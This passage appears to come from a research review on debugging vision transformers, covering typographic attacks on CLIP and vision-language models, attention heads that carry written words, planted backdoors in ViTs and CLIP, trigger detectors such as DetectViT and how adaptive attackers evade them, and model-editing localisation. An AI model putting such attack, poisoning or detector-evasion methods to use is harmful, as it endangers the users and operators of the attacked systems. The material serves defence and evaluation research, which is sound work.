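| Both | 73 | 67 | 88 |

Accuracy on ImageNet fell by 0.7 points. Joseph and colleagues claim to beat the previous best defence on PAINT, but one point on that set is about one photograph. The gain on Disentangling from combining the methods is more interesting. Defense-Prefix changes only the captions and the suppressed features affect only the image, so a developer can use both without conflict.

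The same approach helped much less with background shortcuts. On Waterbirds, suppressing background features raised worst-group accuracy from 22.4% to 24.6% at best, or to 36.6% when the researchers accepted a loss of up to four points in the other groups. They suggest that diffuse features such as backgrounds become entangled with others early in the network. Errors caused by written words may be unusually easy to repair this way.

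### Finding text heads without labels

Dyslexify needs labelled images, both clean and attacked, to decide which heads to keep. Its attention score, like attention maps, also ignores what the head copies. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) try to solve both problems by examining what each head outputs.

They train a variant of the sparse autoencoder on each attention block in the last fifth of the network. Each head has its own encoder and therefore its own dictionary of features, whereas an ordinary sparse autoencoder would mix the outputs of all the heads. A shared decoder uses the heads' features to predict what the whole block adds to the residual stream. Two scores then help separate the heads that carry text from the rest.

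The Clarity Score is the average cosine similarity between the CLIP vectors of the images that activate a feature most. It is high for a mallard feature, which responds to pictures that look alike, and low for a lettering feature, which responds to product labels, book covers and watermarks that otherwise have little in common. The method needs no labels or attacked images. It averages the scores of each head's features and selects heads whose average is at least one standard deviation below the mean for their layer.

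The normalised Text Attribution Score (nTAS) uses images with text added at a known place. Let $a_j$ be the head's attention weight on token $j$, and $g_j$ how strongly the content at that token matches a feature. The feature's activation is $b = \sum_k a_k g_k$, and the rate at which it changes as token $j$'s attention score rises is

$$r_j = a_j\,(g_j - b)$$

The researchers average the positive values of $r_j$ over the text patches to get $R_{\text{text}}$, and over the other patches to get $R_{\text{other}}$. Then

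$$\mathrm{nTAS} = \frac{R_{\text{text}}}{R_{\text{text}} + R_{\text{other}}}$$

Suppose a head gives 0.8 of its attention to a text patch that contributes nothing to the feature ($g = 0$), and 0.2 to an object patch with $g = 5$. Then $b = 1$, the text patch gets $0.8 \times (0 - 1) = -0.8$, and the object patch gets $0.2 \times (5 - 1) = 0.8$. The nTAS is zero, but Dyslexify's attention score would be 0.8, which would mark the head as a text reader.

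In the selected heads, Liu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1, so that the class token receives nothing from the patches. They also built a gated version that does so only when a head is unusually active, which they define as the head adding a vector longer than $\mu + \theta\sigma$ to the class token. Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of that vector's length for the same head on clean images.

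The best $\theta$ was 0.25 in four of the ten combinations of model and score, which is a low threshold for "unusually active". If the lengths followed a normal distribution, about 40% of clean images would exceed it for any given head.

### How the methods compare

The table shows Liu and colleagues' averages over five OpenCLIP models, with their re-run of Dyslexify beside the original figures. ImageNet-100-Text-D is a new set of 5,000 photographs to which an image-editing model has added words, for example as neon signs, billboards or speech balloons.

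| Method | Settings tuned on attacked images | Clean ImageNet-100 | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | ImageNet-100-Text-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 | 57.7 |
| Defense-Prefix | The prefix itself | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 70.1 |
| Dyslexify, original | Choice of heads | 81.0 | 68.5 | 70.7 | 72.2 | – |
| Dyslexify, re-run | Choice of heads | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 | 71.4 |
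| Clarity Score | None | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 | 75.3 |
| nTAS | Selection threshold | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 | 76.7 |
| Clarity Score, gated | $\theta$ | 81.4 | 67.7 | 76.8 | 68.4 | 74.8 |
| nTAS, gated | Selection threshold and $\theta$ | 81.2 | 69.4 | 73.0 | 70.5 | 76.2 |

Only the ungated Clarity Score is fully label-free, because the researchers chose the gate's $\theta$ by maximising accuracy on half of ImageNet-100-Text-D. The gated results on that set may therefore be slightly too high. The ungated version is also the riskiest. It lowered ViT-bigG's clean accuracy by 3.3 points, although the researchers report a loss of up to 1% in the abstract. With the gate, the loss was 0.4 points.

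The size of nTAS's lead over Dyslexify depends on whether the comparison uses the re-run or the original results. On RTA-100, nTAS is 4.7 points ahead of the re-run but only 2.3 ahead of the original, and on PAINT the original has the highest score of all. The re-run used less data. Hufe and colleagues say that a much smaller sample gives nearly the same circuits and similar robustness, but the re-run does not support this for ViT-H, which scored 53.9% on Disentangling instead of 72.2%.

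The comparisons on the two small benchmarks also seem to use different sets of photographs for different methods. The percentages for Liu and colleagues' own methods are consistent with 160 images in the Disentangling set and 110 in PAINT, while those for Defense-Prefix and the re-run of Dyslexify are consistent with 180 and 103. RTA-100 is therefore the safer basis for comparison, and most of the advantage there comes from the larger models. In ViT-H, nTAS scored 75.6% and the original Dyslexify 68.3%, but in ViT-L Dyslexify led by 71.0% to 67.7%.

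*Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, a related paper by the same group (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), replaces the dictionaries with random directions in each head's output space and calculates the nTAS for each direction as if it were a feature. A head's score is the average over all its directions, and the method selects heads that score more than one standard deviation above the mean for their layer. The search uses 1,280 images and takes less than a minute, while Dyslexify's search on the full training set takes one to seven hours. The method averaged 71.7% on RTA-100, 78.7% on Disentangling and 74.7% on PAINT, and lost half a point on clean images.

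The paper justifies using random directions by arguing that, among enough of them, a few will happen to point along the direction that encodes text. But the score is an average over all the vectors, so those few can hardly determine it. A simpler explanation is that, in these heads, text patches affect the output more than other patches do along almost any direction. A test in the label-free paper supports this. The researchers ranked heads by how much accuracy removing each one recovered, then compared that ranking with the rankings produced by different scores. A score without any dictionary had a rank correlation of 0.65 in ViT-B and 0.40 in ViT-H, slightly higher than nTAS with dictionaries (0.57 and 0.35).

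### Does the choice of heads matter?

Removing random heads improved results considerably in several of the experiments on backgrounds and bias, so a control is important here too. Liu and colleagues drew 20 random sets of late heads for each model, each the same size as the set the Clarity Score selected. On images with added text, the average change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 5.1 points in ViT-B to a gain of 7.9 in ViT-H. Random removal also lowered accuracy on clean images by between 3.9 and 11.6 points.

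The selected heads gave gains of 12.8 to 23.3 points, more than the best random set in every model, though the margin in ViT-bigG was only 0.2 points. The random sets therefore explain little of the improvement in most models, which makes this one of the better-supported diagnoses of a fault in a ViT.

The "text heads" may not respond specifically to text. When the researchers replaced real words with scrambled letter shapes, the nTAS ranking of heads stayed almost the same in ViT-B (a rank correlation of 0.98) and similar in ViT-H (0.79). The heads therefore appear to respond to the look of writing, whether or not it forms a word. In ViT-B, a plain coloured or blank border predicted the important heads about as well as text did, so some of them may respond to whatever lies along the edge of the picture, where the researchers placed the text.

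The Clarity Score is less reliable when many images carry the same few words. It uses CLIP to measure how alike images are, and CLIP can rate images as similar because they share text, even if the rest of their content differs. With only five different words on the images, the score's correlation with the heads' measured importance fell from 0.61 to 0.17 in ViT-B and from 0.28 to zero in ViT-H. Comparing the same images with DINOv2, which was not trained on captions, avoided the problem.

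### Late heads or early layers?

*Dyslexify* locates the fault in a few attention heads in the second half of the network. Żukowska and colleagues found that steering only the early part of their typographic circuit also weakens the attack. The two results are compatible because they concern different stages of the same process.

Dyslexify probed only the class token. A late head can copy a word there only if earlier layers have already computed a representation of it in the patch tokens, and probes on the class token would miss that stage. The argument for ignoring MLP blocks has the same limitation. These blocks make the word harder to decode from the class token, but they may still help to recognise letters in the patches.

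A successful repair also doesn't show where the fault begins, because an intervention anywhere between the letters and the answer can interrupt the attack. Joseph and colleagues succeeded by suppressing text features in the last layer, after all the heads had finished. In ViT-B, Dyslexify's highest-scoring head is in layer 6, but Liu and colleagues looked only at the last fifth of the network and achieved about the same accuracy on RTA-100 (68.7% for nTAS, 68.3% for Dyslexify).

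The word probably enters the class token through the late heads, so they are a good place to intervene if only the class token matters. To determine where the model first encodes the word, researchers could steer the early circuit and then probe the patch tokens to see whether they still encode it.

### Can anyone test these defences against an adaptive attacker?

An attacker can search for typographic attacks without gradients, using only forward passes. Hufe and colleagues call adaptive testing infeasible because these attacks are not differentiable, but they have released their repaired models, so anyone can run such a search.

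The results on fixed benchmarks suggest that the search would often succeed. After Liu and colleagues repaired ViT-L with random directions, it still chose the written word for 21.2% of the images in RTA-100, down from 39.0%. Each image carries only one note, written without the repair in mind. If five notes each had an independent 21.2% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 70% of the time ($1 - 0.788^5$). The true figure is probably lower, because some objects are easier to mislabel than others and so the attempts would not be independent, but it should be well above 21%.

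The claim about gradients is also too strong. The choice of a word is discrete, but its colour, opacity and position can vary smoothly, and gradients still pass through a network when some heads are switched off. Hufe and colleagues warn that someone could craft inputs to increase the circuit heads' attention to the image, which would make attacks on unrepaired models more effective. Inputs crafted in the same way to target the remaining heads would be an adaptive attack on the repaired model.

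Liu and colleagues are more open about this limitation. They describe their method as a static defence against a static family of attacks, and list strategies they did not test, including heavily warped or very faint text and attacks aimed at heads the method did not select. Against the gated version, an attacker could also keep the text weak enough that no head crosses its threshold.

### Do the repairs protect vision-language models?

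Many applications don't use CLIP's class token. LLaVA and similar vision-language models pass the patch tokens to a language model, which answers questions about the image. Dyslexify stops certain heads from writing to the class token but leaves the patches unchanged, so the misleading text can still reach the language model. Hufe and colleagues acknowledge that this may limit the method's usefulness for such models, and they did not test it on them.

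Liu and colleagues tested a modified repair that sets the output of the selected heads to zero for every token in the image encoders of three model families, Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma3. Many of these encoders have no class token, so the researchers scored heads using the top left patch instead, on the grounds that ViTs store information about the whole image in redundant patches. This assumption is doubtful because the corner is not always one of those patches.

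The test was RIO-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images with misleading text. Average accuracy rose by 1.0 to 1.6 points in the Qwen3-VL models and by 1.5 to 1.7 in the Gemma3 models, and hardly changed in InternVL3.5. These gains are small compared with the accuracy lost to misleading text, though the abstract calls them substantial. In the label-free paper, which used dictionaries trained on each model's own encoder, Gemma3 12B answered 94.6% of questions correctly without misleading text and 49.9% on the easiest attacked set. The repair raised accuracy on the attacked set to 52.3%, recovering about a twentieth of the loss.

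Even this small gain may not depend on which heads are removed. In a separate run on the same attacked set, removing the selected heads raised Gemma3 12B's accuracy from 50.7% to 51.7%, and removing an equal number of random heads raised it to 51.8%. Removing the selected heads worked better only on the hardest set, with 46.9% accuracy against 46.0%. The comparison used a single random draw, and Liu and colleagues do not claim that their selection works better than random in these models. The improvement in Qwen3-VL 8B was statistically clear, from 2,349 to 2,416 correct answers out of 3,166 on the easiest set, but they report no random control for that model.

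Neither paper measures whether its repair harms the model's ability to read useful text. The questions in these tests all required the model to ignore the text. But people often use vision-language models to read signs, menus and documents, and the heads that carry a misleading word probably carry useful ones too. Liu and colleagues leave the effect on reading to future work, although the losses that Dyslexify caused in CLIP suggest that it could be large.

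## Tests of the debugging methods themselves

A repair can work even when the diagnosis behind it is wrong. In several of the bias experiments, for instance, removing random attention heads produced part of the improvement. To evaluate a debugging method, researchers need cases where they know the right answer in advance. The most direct test is to damage a model on purpose and check whether the method finds the damage.

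In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested heatmaps and similar explanations on faults in the training data, in the model itself, and in the images it received after training. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) proposed a shared collection of misleading datasets and deliberately faulty models, and warned that results from existing tests might not carry over to real use. For ViTs, public collections of models with backdoors now partly serve this purpose.

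### Removing a planted backdoor

A backdoor is a fault that an attacker builds into a model. In the usual version, the attacker adds a trigger, such as a small patch, to some of the training images and relabels them as a target class. The trained model then works normally on images without the trigger but predicts the target class for images that contain it. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) cites earlier work in which poisoning 0.01% of the training data was enough to implant a backdoor in a ResNet version of CLIP.

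Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, studied public ViT-B/16 models with backdoors. They ran each model on the same $n$ images with and without the trigger, and averaged the difference in activations at every layer $l$:

$$r^l = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(x_{i,\text{trigger}}^l - x_i^l\big)$$

They then chose the layer where this direction began to have the most influence on the answer, and removed its direction from every matrix that writes to the residual stream:

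$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top} W$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the chosen direction, scaled to length one. For example, if $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8)$ and a component would have written $(5, 5)$, then 7 units of its output lie along $\hat{r}$. After the edit, the component writes $(5, 5) - 7 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, -0.6)$, which has no part along $\hat{r}$.

In the 33 models whose backdoors worked at least 90% of the time, the edit reduced the attack's average success rate from 97.7% to 6.7%. Accuracy on clean images fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%, so general damage to the models does not explain the drop in attack success. The models also correctly classified 64.7% of the images with triggers, up from 2.1%. The main exception was in CIFAR-100 models, for an attack that blends a faint pattern into the whole image.

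This is strong evidence that a single direction carries most of these backdoors. It does not show that a defender could find the direction, because calculating it requires images with the trigger. Karayalçin and colleagues make the same point and do not present the edit as a defence.

### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

The backdoor direction is just an average of differences. When researchers can collect images with and without a concept, they can calculate such an average or train a linear probe. An SAE has to do better than these methods to be worth training. In the search for CLIP's text-reading heads, learned dictionaries did no better than a score computed without them.

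SAEs may be more useful for finding concepts that nobody has thought to look for. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents them as a way to generate testable hypotheses about vision models. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Peng, Movva and colleagues whose title similarly recommends SAEs for discovering unknown concepts but not for acting on known ones. This reply to critics does not defend SAEs for cases where a probe would work, which include most of the SAE repairs described earlier, because the researchers already knew they were looking for text or backgrounds. The 2026 paper also cites a paper by Paulo and Belrose whose title reports that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. If so, whether a suspicious feature turns up may depend on the training run.

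A planted fault could test whether SAE features help people discover faults. One team would train a shortcut into a model, and a second team, knowing nothing about it, would inspect the SAE features and list any that looked suspicious. The second team would be scored on how often it named the real shortcut and how many harmless features it wrongly flagged. SAEs would have helped if this team outscored a control group that looked only at the model's errors. Otherwise, the features might still describe the model accurately without helping anyone find the fault.

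Tests with known answers are harder to build for realistic images than for synthetic ones. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes one dataset, SUB, that changes single attributes of birds in a controlled way. But SUB was designed for a different type of model, so sparse autoencoders still lack a test of this kind on complex images.

### Detecting a backdoor without knowing the trigger

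Karayalçin and colleagues also tried to detect backdoors from the weights alone. A classifier has one vector for each class, and their method checks whether the early layers write unusually strongly along one of these vectors, as they might if a backdoor had created a shortcut to the target class. The check takes about a minute per model. Among attacks with triggers that are hard to see, it easily detected WaNet, which slightly warps the image, and BPP, which alters its colour values, but SSBA, which hides a different pattern in each image, was often borderline. The method missed patch triggers completely. The main results cover only models with backdoors, so they do not show how often the method would wrongly flag a clean one.

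Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DetectViT*, report false alarms as well as detections. Their method flags individual images while the model is running, using the attention that the class token pays to the patches. They expected a visible patch to draw all the heads to the same place, and a faint pattern across the whole image to affect some heads much more than others. Let $a^{l,h}$ be the attention of head $h$ in layer $l$, rescaled so that its weights on the patches sum to one. The two scores are

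$$S_{\text{cons}} = \max_l\; \operatorname*{mean}_{h<h'}\; \cos\big(a^{l,h}, a^{l,h'}\big), \qquad S_{\text{var}} = \max_l\; \mathrm{Var}_h\Big(-\sum_i a_i^{l,h}\log a_i^{l,h}\Big)$$

$S_{\text{cons}}$ measures how similar the heads' attention is. The sum in $S_{\text{var}}$ is the entropy of a head's attention, which is low when the head concentrates on a few patches. With four patches, a head that attends to only one has an entropy of 0, and a head that attends equally to all four has an entropy of about 1.39. The variance of the two entropies is 0.48 in a layer with one head of each kind, and 0 in a layer with two heads of the same kind.

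The researchers calculate both scores for 128 ordinary images and set each threshold three standard deviations above the mean. They flag an image if either score exceeds its threshold. The calibration images can come from a different dataset than the one the model will process, and the table shows the effect of using a different dataset. BadViT, TrojViT and BadCLIP use patch triggers, and BadVision uses a faint pattern to attack LLaVA's image encoder.

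| Attack | Detected (%) | False alarms (%) | False alarms with six other calibration sets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | 100.0 | 1.6 | 1.9–9.4 |
| TrojViT | 90.8 | 5.9 | 3.7–13.7 |
| BadCLIP | 100.0 | 0.2 | 2.7–8.5 |
| BadVision | 96.0 | 3.0 | 0.2–5.8 |

Five existing methods did worse overall. One of them, BackdoorIDS, detected only 5% of the images in the TrojViT attack because it examines the encoder's output, while that backdoor is in the classification head. The 0.17% false-alarm rate in the *DetectViT* abstract depends on the default calibration set of nature photographs. With any of the other six sets, the rate for BadCLIP was at least 15 times as high. If the scores were normally distributed, each threshold would produce false alarms on fewer than 0.15% of clean images, so the calibration images often represent the test images poorly.

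Even a low false-alarm rate can be a problem when attacks are rare. The tests added triggers to 5% of the images. If only 10 images in 10,000 contained a trigger, then at the rates for TrojViT, the method would catch about 9 of them and raise about 593 false alarms. This might be acceptable if an alarm only leads to a second automatic check, but it would overwhelm a person who had to review every flagged image.

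Huang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the method and trains the backdoor to keep both scores low. For BadCLIP, detection fell to 0.3%, but the attack's success rate also fell, from nearly 100% to 14.9%. BadViT remained fully effective and fully detectable, while the model's accuracy on clean images fell from 83.0% to 40.7%. The paper's conclusion that an attacker cannot hide these signals without destroying the attack is too strong. When the BadVision attacker suppressed only the variance score, the method detected nothing and the attack still succeeded 35% of the time, which is enough for someone who can submit several images. The adaptive training did not change the TrojViT attack, because that backdoor leaves the encoder untouched. A better test would be to redesign the trigger patch so that fewer attention heads attend to it.

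*DetectViT* shows that attention maps can help detect triggered images even though they are unreliable as explanations. For detection, the maps only have to differ between clean and triggered images. They do not have to identify what caused the answer, and *DetectViT* does not identify which component to repair.

Methods that inspect a model's components should also have to outperform methods that don't examine them. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) searches for a small change to the pixels that pushes many ordinary images into the same class, which is a sign of a backdoor. In a test with three triggers planted in CLIP's image encoder, it separated poisoned models from clean ones and found the target class without examining heads or neurons. Such a search might also supply the trigger that Karayalçin and colleagues' edit requires, although the reconstructed trigger could differ from the real one.

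### Faults from moving a model between systems

Backdoors are malicious, but a model can also break when engineers move it to a new system. A converter may store a weight matrix in the wrong order, for example, or the new software may deliver images with the colour channels reversed. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, planted such faults in four vision models, including a ViT-B/16. They then asked an agent, the language model Claude Opus 5.5 with access to the weights and a limited number of test runs, to decide whether anything was wrong, explain it, and repair it. They measured recovery as

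$$\mathrm{rec} = \frac{s_{\text{edit}} - s_{\text{fault}}}{s_{\text{sound}} - s_{\text{fault}}}$$

where the three scores are those of the edited, faulty and sound models. If a fault reduces accuracy from 80% to 60% and the edit brings it back to 77%, recovery is 17/20 = 0.85. The researchers counted 0.8 or more as a repair.

The agent repaired 123 of 162 faulty models and left all 21 sound models unchanged. Most of the repair studies in earlier sections did not include sound models as a control. With only 21 of them here, however, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 13%.

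In the ViT, the agent often overlooked faults that lowered accuracy by only one to three points. Many convolutional networks store the typical mean and spread of their activations from training, which the agent can compare with the activations it observes. A ViT's layer normalisation does not store these statistics. When the researchers supplied reference statistics from the sound model, the agent stopped missing these faults. This suggests that developers could make such faults easier to detect, with little effort, by saving activation statistics for every layer while the model is known to work.

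Li and colleagues also wrote a repair script after seeing the faults and the agent's solutions. On the segmentation and detection models, the script repaired 30 of 48 faults and the agent 33. On five types of fault that were new to both, the agent repaired all 15 faults and the script only 4. An agent is therefore most useful when nobody knows what kind of fault to expect.

In these tests, a correct diagnosis led to a repair in 115 of 124 runs, while none of the 13 runs with a wrong diagnosis ended in a repair. A single AI assistant judged the diagnoses, but it did so before seeing that round's scores. These faults are unusual because nearly all of them have an exact inverse. For example, someone who knows that two blocks have changed places can swap them back. A shortcut that a model learned in training has no such inverse, so a correct diagnosis may be much less likely to lead to a repair.

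### Is the place where a behaviour is found the best place to change it?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this link in language models. They questioned an argument that much earlier work had taken for granted:

1. A model stores a given fact in particular layers.
2. Causal tracing can find those layers.
3. The best place to change a behaviour is where the model stores it.
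4. Edits should therefore work better in the layers that tracing identifies.

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching. The researcher adds noise to the words that name the subject, restores the clean activations of a few layers, and measures what fraction of the lost probability returns. GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the completion of "The Space Needle is in the city of", and noise reduces this to 0.001. If restoring some layers raised it to 0.5, the tracing effect of those layers would be $(0.5 - 0.001)/(0.923 - 0.001) = 0.54$.

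Hase and colleagues compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of an edit there, using 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. Each edit replaced a fact with a false one, such as that a university in Madrid is in Sweden. They mainly used ROME, a method that changes the weights of one MLP block. At layer 6, ROME's usual target, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, tracing effect and edit success were almost unrelated.

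The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. This is partly because the task was easy. ROME's average score exceeded 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little for tracing to explain. But tracing also added little across four editing methods and five versions of the task, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

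Hase and colleagues reject premise 3 and keep a version of premise 2. They think tracing correctly shows where a fact is present as the model runs, but that an edit elsewhere can override it because every layer adds to the same running sum. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." A successful edit is therefore weak evidence for a diagnosis, since an edit in a different place might have worked equally well.

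The result applies only partly to ViTs. Hase and colleagues studied MLP layers in two language models, using short English sentences about facts, and they warn against generalising further. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) also describes it as an open question whether patterns from factual recall hold for other kinds of learning.

*Dyslexify* chooses heads in CLIP by the effect of switching them off, so its search already tests the repair. The objection is stronger when a researcher picks a component from its label or attention map and then edits it. The typographic studies partly fit Hase and colleagues' explanation, since repairs worked in early layers, late attention heads and last-layer features. But random sets of heads did much worse than the selected ones in most models, so the location of the repair still matters.

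*Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) drops premise 3 and chooses where to edit by how well edits work there. The goal is to correct a ViT using a single misclassified image, such as a volleyball labelled as a basketball. The correction should extend to similar images without changing the answers on unrelated ones.

The researchers first fine-tuned the MLP or attention blocks in every group of three consecutive layers, using 100 volleyball errors. The MLP blocks of layers 8 to 10 gave the best balance between fixing errors and leaving unrelated images unaffected, while editing attention blocks affected too many unrelated images. They then trained a second network to choose which weights in those three MLP blocks to change for a given image. In each training step, they pasted a patch from another photograph onto an image, fine-tuned the chosen weights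 to restore the model's original answer, and adjusted the second network based on how well this worked.

The method balanced the two goals better than the others tested on a new set of over 4,000 images that the original ViT tended to misclassify. ROME did poorly. However, the method clearly beat a random choice of weights within the same three blocks only when the edit changed less than about 1.65% of the model's parameters. Much of the benefit therefore came from changing few weights and from picking the right blocks, which the researchers had done by trial and error.

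Later work on language models also chooses where to edit by testing different locations. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) reports that ordinary fine-tuning beats specialised editing methods when it is restricted to locations that worked well in experiments.

Nobody seems to have repeated Hase and colleagues' comparison for faults in ViTs, though it would be straightforward. For each image with a misleading word, a researcher could measure how much patching each head restores the correct answer, then apply the same small repair to each head separately. If the patching results predicted which repair would work better than always choosing the same default head did, localisation would be worth doing to guide repairs. Otherwise, a developer would do better to try repairs in several places and keep the best, even though the diagnosis could still be correct.

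### Can people foresee the model's failures?

The tests so far compare an explanation with the model, as do three criteria by Jacovi and Goldberg that Kadem and Zheng describe. Removing the components identified as important in an explanation should harm performance substantially, removing the others should not, and two models that compute the same function should receive the same explanation. Backup components can make the first two criteria ambiguous. Even an explanation that meets all three might not help a person predict what the model will do.

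Transparency can mean one thing for engineers and another for people who don't build the model. Engineers need an explanation they can act on, such as the backdoor direction, which they can remove to repair the model. But that direction is only a list of 768 numbers, and a hospital or regulator could not tell from it which images will set off the backdoor. They need to foresee the model's failures so that they can decide where to allow its use.

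An explanation that helps someone repair a model may help only a little in predicting its errors. Someone who knows that certain heads carry written words to CLIP's class token can expect written words to cause errors, but can't tell which words are most likely to do so. In Żukowska and colleagues' experiments, some words caused errors far more often than others.

The human ratings of SAE features do not settle this question either, because rating a feature is a different task from predicting an answer. Adebayo and colleagues found that, in some settings, the heatmaps for images unlike a model's training data looked similar to those from a model trained on that kind of image. Someone who checked only whether the heatmap looked sensible could miss that the image was unlike the training data.

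A direct test of an explanation would be to have people predict the model's answers on new images. Two groups would see the same sample of its past answers, and one would also receive the explanation. At least half of the test images should be ones the model gets wrong, because on an ordinary sample, participants could score 90% on a model that is 90% accurate by assuming it is always right. If the group with the explanation predicted more of the errors, the explanation would have made the model more transparent to them, at least for images of that kind. If both groups did equally well, the explanation could still be true and useful to an engineer, but it would not help the public anticipate failures.

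Such a study should also include a model without a bug, with an equally detailed explanation, because people who have read about a text-reading circuit may expect errors on any image that contains writing, even those the model classifies correctly.
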